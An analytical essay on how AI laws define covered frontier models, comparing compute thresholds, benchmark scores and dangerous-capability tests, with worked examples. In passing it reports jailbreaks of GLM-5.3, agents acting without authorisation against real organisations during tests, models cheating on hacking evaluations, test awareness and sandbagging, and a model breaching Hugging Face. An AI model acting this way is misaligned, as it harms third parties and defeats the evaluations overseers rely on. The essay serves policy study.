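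Kimi K3 did not fully match Mythos Preview, since it averaged only 17 steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent testers also rated the model highly. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The catch-up lag was therefore between three and a half and almost six months, depending on whether one success counts as a match.

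The leading developers had meanwhile gone much further. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, models went from occasional success on a weak network to success in every completed run on a hardened one in only eight months.

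A legal threshold would have to specify how often a model must succeed. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds a tenth of the time, a tester who runs ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing only failures and passing the model as safe. Ten failures in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. An attacker can also try again, although a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders. It therefore seems right to treat a single genuine success as proof of the capability, but to require far more than ten failures before concluding that the model lacks it.

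### What makes the tests unreliable

Unlike training compute, a capability can't be measured until there is a model to test, and outsiders usually learn the results even later. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it. Developers can solve this by testing partly trained versions and finishing the tests before release, as the leaders already do. Anthropic knew enough about Mythos Preview to offer it at first only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 software flaws. Some duties, such as protecting the weights from theft during training, have to begin before there are any test results, so they need another trigger.

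Testing could also be a heavy burden for a small developer. One attempt at AISI's first network costs less than $100 in computing, so the main expense is the experts who build the tests and interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Testing can also be dangerous. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A start-up that has to run the same tests alone may do worse than a government institute.

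Followers have one advantage in that the leaders and the institutes have already designed the tests. Birch could hand its model to AISI, CAISI or an approved company and pay for the staff time. Governments could also pay to test the smallest developers' models, which would cost little compared with the harm they are trying to prevent.

Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have given a higher score. AISI has found that raising such limits also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it revised this to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability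 is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also made little special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

A regulator can deal with part of this by specifying the number of attempts, the amount of computing and the tools allowed in each test, and by requiring that safeguards be turned off. It should also set thresholds with a margin of safety, as Raman and colleagues recommend, so that a model counts as dangerous somewhat before tests show that it is. The regulator would need to revise the test conditions regularly, because attackers can afford more computing as prices fall. The developer should not be the only tester, since it may prefer not to find dangerous capabilities.

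Models may also recognise a test. When AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and part of its recent research history, despite precautions. A model that can do this might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and a model that cheats can score points without having the skill. To catch cheating, testers can read the record of each attempt. To counter sandbagging, they can train the model briefly on the task, which often reveals an ability it had not shown. Neither method is certain to work. But once testers have ruled out cheating, a success is good evidence that the model has the capability, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

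A correct test result for an open-weight model can go out of date. If Cedar had released the weights of a model that scored 58, someone else could have raised its score past 60 with a little more training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not prevent this. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but that its effects might not survive later fine-tuning. The best precaution is for the developer to try the fine-tuning itself and test the resulting model before release. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and outside reviewers commented on its methods. Such a test covers only the fine-tuning techniques known at the time, so an open-weight model close to the threshold needs another test when better techniques appear.

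### Testing in two stages

The main response to most of these problems is a two-stage law, like the one Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. An easily measured signal, such as compute or a general benchmark score, triggers a duty to investigate the model. If tests then find dangerous capabilities, the developer must add safeguards.

A two-stage law depends on its initial screen, because nobody has to test a model that the screen misses. A general benchmark would have caught Kimi K2.5, which falls below both the American and the European compute thresholds. But a benchmark score is not available before training, and a specialised biological model might score badly. It would be safest to require testing if a model exceeds either a compute threshold or a benchmark score, with a separate trigger for models trained mainly on biological data.

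### Perplexity as a cheap signal

OpenAI's leaders have suggested a different general measure. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

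perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity has advantages as a first-stage signal. Measuring it takes one pass through a text, with no experts or simulated networks, and a developer can track it throughout training. It also changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

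Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The first and third objections are connected because reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore put its compute into reinforcement learning and make its model more capable without changing the official figure.

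Gaming is easier to prevent, at least in part, because a regulator could keep the text secret, so that developers couldn't train on it, and measure every model the same way. But followers would remain a problem, because a distilled model may be much better at solving problems than at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity might therefore give early warning of a leader's next large model but miss Cedar's. Perplexity would be a reasonable addition to the first stage but a poor replacement for compute and benchmarks. It can't serve as the second stage because it doesn't measure any particular danger.

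### Models that the first stage misses

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the Act's compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people who use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

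This power could reach an efficient follower such as Kimi K2.5, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission or its scientists must find the model themselves. Second, the standard is still equivalence to high-impact capabilities, which the Commission interprets relative to the leading models, so the bar rises as they improve. A dangerous model well behind the leaders might not qualify on capability, and the Commission would have to rely on its impact instead. A direct test of dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem.

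### The capability test applied to Alder, Birch and Cedar

A definition based on dangerous capabilities covers all three developers from the day of release: Alder from month 0, Birch from month 9 and Cedar from month 15. All three stay covered when Alder releases its second model, and the definition covers that model too. It never covers the older model that scores 45.

This assumes that somebody tests the models. The table shows which models a two-stage law would require to be tested if, for example, a general score of 55 triggered testing.

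| First-stage trigger | Alder's first model | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| More than 10^25 operations | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| General score of at least 55 | Tested | Tested | Tested |

If the American compute threshold were the only trigger, the law would not cover Cedar, even though Cedar's model exactly fits the law's definition of danger. Errors in the second stage also matter. If a weak test understated every score by four points, all three models would appear to score 58, and a law with a cutoff of exactly 60 would not treat them as dangerous. With a five-point safety margin, the tester would treat any result of 55 or more as dangerous, which would include all three.

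## How thresholds are revised, and in which direction

A regulator that wants a compute threshold to keep covering only the few leading developers has to raise it as training runs grow. But if the aim is to keep covering the same capability, the regulator has to lower the threshold, because followers need less compute each year to reach that capability.

### One threshold revised two ways

Suppose a regulator took over the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden introduced it, and revised it for three years. To keep pace with the leaders, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year, the threshold would have had to reach

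10^26 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3×10^28

To keep pace with a fixed capability, the regulator would have used the efficiency formula, with the compute needed falling threefold a year:

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7×10^24

The first threshold is about 3,400 times the second, and the gap widens another 15-fold every year.

Both rates are uncertain. Grok 4's training run in July 2025 used ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra's at the end of 2023, which implies growth closer to fourfold a year. The estimate of efficiency gains also has a wide margin of error. But even with fourfold growth and the slowest efficiency gain in that margin, one threshold would be almost 400 times the other after three years.

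The higher threshold would probably cover no models, since Kumar and Manning expected only two above 10^27 by the end of 2026. There is precedent for this, because no model had passed 10^26 when Biden signed the order. The lower threshold would cover more than the 77 models they forecast for 10^25. It would include efficient models such as Kimi K2.5, but also many weak ones, because a developer with poor or outdated methods can use a lot of compute and still produce a weak model.

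Alder, Birch and Cedar show the same split over a shorter time. A threshold of 10^26 at month 0 either rises to 7.5×10^26 or falls to 2.5×10^25 by month 15. The table assumes that the regulator applies the new threshold to existing models.

| Model | Compute | Threshold follows the leaders | Threshold unchanged | Threshold follows capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's first | 4×10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
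| Birch | 1.5×10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Alder's second | 2×10^27 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar | 3×10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update SB 53's main definitions. Under the statute, "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well-resourced.

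At face value, these goals favour moving the threshold with the leading developers. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly interprets the review as protection against "scope creep" when cheaper computing brings more developers over the threshold.

The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes
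- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three closely match Heim and Koessler's reasons for preferring compute. They count against a capability test, which needs a trained model and expert testers. None of the five is about the danger from models below the threshold. The department could still raise that danger, because the statute also requires it to assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, and finding (n) mentions catastrophic risk from models behind the frontier.

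Capabilities may also become easier for outsiders to verify. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed bills that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due within weeks. In August, the State of California's register of reports owed to the Legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed.

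Earlier bills would have let officials change the definition themselves. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated it by regulation every year, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost floor. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Amendments in September 2025 replaced that power with yearly advice from the department, according to the Assembly's analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

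California can therefore change its definition only by passing another law. A March 2025 draft of the California Report called for thresholds that are "readily updated to avoid ossification", and the law firm BCLP's *From veto to victory California's TFAIA establishes blueprint for frontier AI governance* quotes that line in praise of the review. The review falls well short of that standard because the Legislature is free to ignore it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. On the same timetable, even if legislators act at once, a bill based on the first recommendations would take effect in January 2028, a year after the department made them.

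### The European Commission's power to act alone

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make it necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that it writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

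The examples support opposite revisions. Better algorithms let a follower reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford large training runs, so the threshold should rise if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The Commission's view that "most advanced" moves with the market makes an increase more likely.

There has also been political pressure to raise thresholds. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and safety advocate, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold while giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states in September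 2025 and wanted to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged a change to the AI Act's threshold, Bertuzzi later reported. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change it, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the number of models covered by the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, according to Kumar and Manning's forecasts. Cedar's model would no longer be covered unless the Commission found it and designated it individually.

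The Commission could avoid some of this loss because Article 51(3) also allows it to supplement its benchmarks and indicators. It could raise the compute threshold to spare developers of large but mediocre models, and also adopt a benchmark score that covers efficient ones. Doing both would be more useful than moving the compute threshold alone, in either direction. However, the score would have to stay fixed, which is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's changing interpretation of "most advanced".

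### A federal power that only goes up

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security revise its thresholds. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but the text includes no power to lower them.

The criteria are much more balanced. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. Relevant factors include advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in development costs, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned.

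An increase-only power makes sense for monetary thresholds, because inflation and growing AI budgets both bring smaller companies over a fixed sum. For compute thresholds, the power can conflict with the criteria. Suppose the Under Secretary finds that followers are training dangerous models with 3×10^25 operations, as Cedar did. The criteria would then favour a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not reduce it from 10^26. Congress would probably also have to act to reverse a mistaken increase.

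One argument for the restriction is that it prevents an official from extending the law to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. It also assures developers below the threshold that no new regulation can bring them in. But this assurance most helps efficient followers, which a fixed compute threshold already misses. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the power to lower the thresholds is missing. It expects the office to be unprepared and underpowered, which would make even well-judged increases less likely.

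The timetable is also slow. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the Under Secretary acted only at the required reviews, responding to a development could take two and a half years, plus the time needed to write the regulation. At the rates used above, the largest training runs would grow 56-fold in those two and a half years, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 16.

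The House referred the bill to two committees in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no further action in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing that month for a committee to consider and amend it. Efforts to pass binding safeguards then stalled in Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

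Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also starts at 10^26 operations but would keep decisions about changing the definition in Congress. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and go to the president, so changing the definition would be hardly easier than passing a new law.

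The senators had more reason than most to keep control of the definition. Their bill would ban developers from releasing a covered model, including as open weights, unless they took part in government testing, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. Whoever moved the threshold would therefore decide which developers needed the government's cooperation to release a model.

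| Law or bill | Who decides on a change | Direction | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislature, on a department's advice | Either | Advice every year |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Either | When necessary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Either | When the Secretary proposes one |

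### How far a federal agency can go

An agency that wants to revise the definition may lack the legal power to do so. *Legal Considerations* explains the obstacles for US federal agencies, beginning with the time it takes to write a regulation. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, take and respond to public comments, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. The steps before that wait can take several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months.

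An agency can move faster by skipping some of these steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the process in the statute.

The courts are a bigger obstacle than they used to be. Until 2024, they generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the statutory term "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 because it was reasonable, but a court today would decide for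 itself which reading of the statute was better.

An agency that had to interpret a phrase such as "most advanced" would run the same risk. The risk is much smaller if Congress explicitly tells the agency to set the definition, as the FRONTIER Act does for increases.

Congress also has to give the agency some guidance, because the nondelegation doctrine bars it from handing its power to make law to the executive branch. In practice the courts have required only an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In 2019, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would have to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only the details to agencies. Whether a threshold should follow the leading developers or a capability looks more like a policy decision than a detail, so a statute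 that left this choice to an agency could be struck down if the Court adopted the stricter test.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold to regulate frontier models for ten years. A new kind of AI then reaches leading capabilities with very little compute. If the agency added a capability test, a court might find that Congress had never clearly authorised the expansion.

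A power to adjust a compute threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, probably doesn't include a power to replace compute with another measure. This is a serious problem, because some followers already need little compute, and changing the measure would often do more good than changing the number.

Legal risk also makes thresholds easier to raise than to lower. A company has reason to sue if a lower threshold would newly cover it. A higher threshold imposes no new duties, so fewer people would have grounds to challenge it, even if it exempted dangerous models.

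Industry sometimes wants a broader law. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly's analysis of SB 53, California's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill left out small developers of dangerous models, and cited DeepSeek as an example. They asked for a law based on the risk of the model, whatever the size of the developer. Their argument is sound, although large companies also have a commercial reason to make it, because they gain if their smaller rivals have the same duties.

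### Adapting without surprising everyone

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The revisions helped for a time, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*.

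Frequent revision also causes problems, because developers need to know their duties before they start training. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft that led to the California Report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) name three obstacles to updating thresholds: companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that agencies will expand their own authority, and agencies may lack the expertise.

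They suggest reviews on a fixed timetable, set criteria, enough notice, and a competent, well-staffed agency. They also suggest a purpose clause that limits what future changes can cover. In one example, an agency could extend the law only to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a particular risk. This guards against overreach better than a power only to raise thresholds, because it would stop the agency from regulating ordinary chatbots but still let it regulate a dangerous model from a fast follower.

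Arnold and Bernardo also warn that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Europe's threshold is already close to that point. It would cover a new model little better than Inflection-2, but it misses Kimi K2.5. No single number can correct both errors, because a higher threshold would miss more models like Kimi K2.5 and a lower one would cover more models like Inflection-2.

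One proposed remedy is an exemption process that could lift the duties attached to a model if it had fallen out of use, or had been deployed for months without materially contributing to a specified risk. The first ground is sensible for closed models, which a developer can withdraw. The second is weak evidence about catastrophes, because a model with a 2% chance each year of contributing to one would have a 99% chance of getting through its first six months without doing so.

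Their other main remedy is to combine compute with tests of capability, which would let legislators pursue both aims at once. The compute threshold could rise with the largest training runs, so that developers of new leading models have to investigate those models. A separate threshold for dangerous capabilities could stay fixed until there is evidence that the danger has fallen.

The regulator could also publish a schedule for raising the threshold, such as a fourfold increase every January. A developer would then know in 2027 what the threshold would be in 2029, and the regulator could correct the schedule at each review if training runs grew faster or slower than expected. Under such a law, Alder would have to test its second model because of its size. Birch and Cedar would fall outside the compute test as the threshold rose, but each would still have to control the dangers of a model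 that scores 62.

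## What each definition rewards

Safety duties take money and time, so a developer near the edge of a definition has a reason to fall outside it. Suppose the full set of duties (a safety framework, tests, an audit and the staff to manage them) would cost Birch $6 million. We can use this invented figure to compare what Birch would save by avoiding each definition with what avoiding it would cost.

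### Training just below the line

Birch used 1.5×10^26 operations, so it could escape the American threshold of 10^26 by cutting its training run by a third. If a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, as Pistillo and Villalobos assumed, the smaller run would increase the error by

(2/3)^(−0.15) − 1 ≈ 6%

Birch would also save about $16 million in chip costs at today's prices. Alternatively, it could wait about five months, until better methods let it train the same model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

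Neither is worth much trouble under SB 53, which gives Birch only the lighter duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, where Birch is in the large tier, staying below the compute threshold would save the whole $6 million. If each month of delay cost Birch $1 million, the five-month wait would cost $5 million, slightly less than it saved.

A smaller, weaker model isn't a bad result for safety unless the developer makes up the lost ability in ways the law doesn't count, such as distillation or longer reasoning when the model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that developers would get under the threshold "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". A regulator would also struggle to tell deliberate avoidance from ordinary engineering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that major companies were already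 turning to longer reasoning because pretraining seemed to be yielding less.

One countermeasure is to count more of the computation that goes into a model. SB 1047 would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning a covered one if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and adjust a model's official compute total for each compute-saving method. But they admit that their estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them, so developers could dispute every adjustment.

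A simpler option is to add a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 5×10^25 operations. Developers above it would file only their compute total, a description of their methods and a few benchmark scores, and the regulator could look more closely at anything surprising. More companies would have to file, and some would try to stay just below the new threshold, but they would gain very little.

### Bunching in other industries

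Economists call this behaviour bunching, and they have measured it where the data are good. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) compared the sizes of French firms from 1995 to 2007 with the smooth pattern its model predicted without those laws. It found more firms than predicted just under 50 employees and fewer just over, and estimated from the size of this distortion that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

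Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) applied the same idea to American banks in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added requirements for banks above certain asset thresholds, including $10 billion, and some banks kept their assets just below a threshold. This bunching implied that the rules were costly, but much less costly than the banks had said. AI companies may also overstate their compliance costs.

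Public data can't show whether AI developers bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. France has many firms and exact head counts, but Epoch AI's list of large models is short, and some of its compute figures could be off by a factor of two. At that precision, a training run of 9×10^24 operations looks the same as one of 1.1×10^25. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 probably both fall below the American threshold, but OpenAI released GPT-5 before SB 53 became law, and Moonshot was short of chips. A regulator could settle the question by collecting exact totals from developers on both sides of the threshold, which is another reason to ask for the short filing.

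### Staying small on paper

A company can't get under SB 53's revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries, because the law counts affiliates' revenue, but it could sell through an independent distributor. If the distributor sold $600 million of access to a model and paid the developer half, the developer would report $300 million and stay below the threshold. Legislators could instead count everything customers pay for the model, whoever collects it. The developer would then need figures from other companies' accounts, and a small laboratory might become a "large" developer because a cloud company sold a lot of access to its model.

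Growing slowly to stay below the threshold makes little sense for most AI companies. A developer with $500 million in sales that gave up 20% growth would lose $100 million in sales to save perhaps $6 million.

Spending is easier to adjust. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Cedar's $300 million over three years averages $100 million a year, so Cedar could fall below the bill's threshold by moving one large purchase from December to January. The FRONTIER Act adds up 36 months of spending, so shifting a purchase by a few weeks rarely helps. But a company that has cut its spending may keep its duties for years.

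Because the Act doesn't count the cost of serving customers, a company near the limit would also gain by assigning as much of its chip bill as possible to that category. Common accounting rules and an outside check would curb this, but they would require more accountants.

### Waiting for the leader

Under a relative definition, Birch can escape the duties by holding its model back for three months, until Alder's second release. If each month of delay costs m and the duties cost D, waiting w months pays when

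w × m < D

If each month of delay loses Birch $1 million, waiting loses it $3 million in total but saves it $6 million. Birch is better off financially releasing at once if each month of delay loses it more than $2 million.

Most commercial followers would probably pass that point. The $2 million a month comes to $24 million a year, or 12% of Birch's revenue, and a company that had just matched the world's best model would expect to gain at least that much. Birch also doesn't know Alder's plans. If Alder were equally likely to release in month 12 or month 18, Birch would wait six months on average, at a cost of $6 million, which would cancel the saving. Waiting is more tempting for a laboratory with few customers to lose.

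If the law covers only models that match or exceed the best, Birch can avoid it more easily by releasing in month 9 with a score of 61, which is still above the danger mark of 60. Developers normally try to score as high as they can on public benchmarks, but losing one point does them almost no harm.

A regulator could deal with both problems by covering models within a few points of the best score, and by keeping each standard in force for a year after somebody beats it. Birch would then have to wait until month 24, which would cost it $15 million. But Cedar would also come under the definition in month 15, along with many other followers, so the group would no longer be small.

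### Not looking too closely

A test for dangerous capabilities gives a developer a reason to test badly. If its model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a developer that makes only three attempts has a 73% chance of missing the ability, compared with 4% if it makes 30. Making fewer attempts would save very little on testing, but it could save the developer the $6 million in duties that a positive result brings.

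OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, is an example of good practice. It requires testers to use the best tools available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it treats the results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But OpenAI wrote those rules for itself, and a competitor can write looser ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. California mostly holds companies to what they have written, which gives them a reason to write less.

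Outside auditors are the obvious remedy, but Bullock expects that if developers choose and pay their auditors, as in Illinois, auditors would compete for business by being less demanding. Bullock prefers a federal agency that licenses auditors, sets rules on conflicts of interest and can revoke licences. That agency would need money and expert staff, and few people in the United States can do this work.

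Evaluation deadlines create another loophole. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under the proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer with something to hide would therefore benefit from answering questions slowly. Pausing the deadline until the developer has answered would fix this, although a short-staffed agency might use the same power to delay honest companies.

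Developers can also fail to look for danger without meaning to. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is another reason for a law to require some basic monitoring and security before any test finds a dangerous capability.

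### Whether safety work holds the leader back

If only Alder has duties, Birch still gets some of the benefit without doing the work. It can use the tests Alder designed, read about the dangers Alder found and copy safeguards Alder describes in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has built a strategy on this, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company shows that careful practices are possible, and competitors adopt them, partly to win over recruits. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

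Other costs fall on whoever takes the precaution, and they recur. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra compute, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models. If a leader had to pay that on everything, and its compute grew fivefold a year, it would need

12 × ln 1.2 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 months

of growth, or about six weeks, to make up the difference. That is a modest handicap for a company six months ahead. It is a large one for a company whose nearest rival is a few weeks behind and has no such duty.

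The first developer to reach a capability also risks government action that no statute describes. According to Bullock, the Trump administration used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. A follower that reaches the same capability six months later may meet a calmer reaction or clearer rules.

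Publishing tests therefore helps everyone, while safeguards put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't pay for them too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the wider question of slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma of the same kind. Each company might accept a delay if all of them delayed, but would lose ground by delaying alone. A legal definition that covers only the leader creates the same problem by placing duties on the leader but not on its rivals.

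### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to do so in an area if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this, then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

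Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, but still applied it in September when it rated Astra Critical. Its announcement linked to the April 2025 version.

The other two leading companies have published similar provisions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents.

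Such clauses have a sensible rationale, since one company's strict filters mostly inconvenience its own customers if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must also stay more protective than its competitor, so two companies with that rule couldn't keep undercutting each other's safeguards.

But the condition is only as strong as the competitor's safeguards. Almost any company could offer stronger safeguards than an open-weight model whose users can remove its filters. The only effective limit would then be the requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that requirement. Several companies could each conclude, correctly, that relaxing their own safeguards added little risk, but together they could make dangerous help much easier to get.

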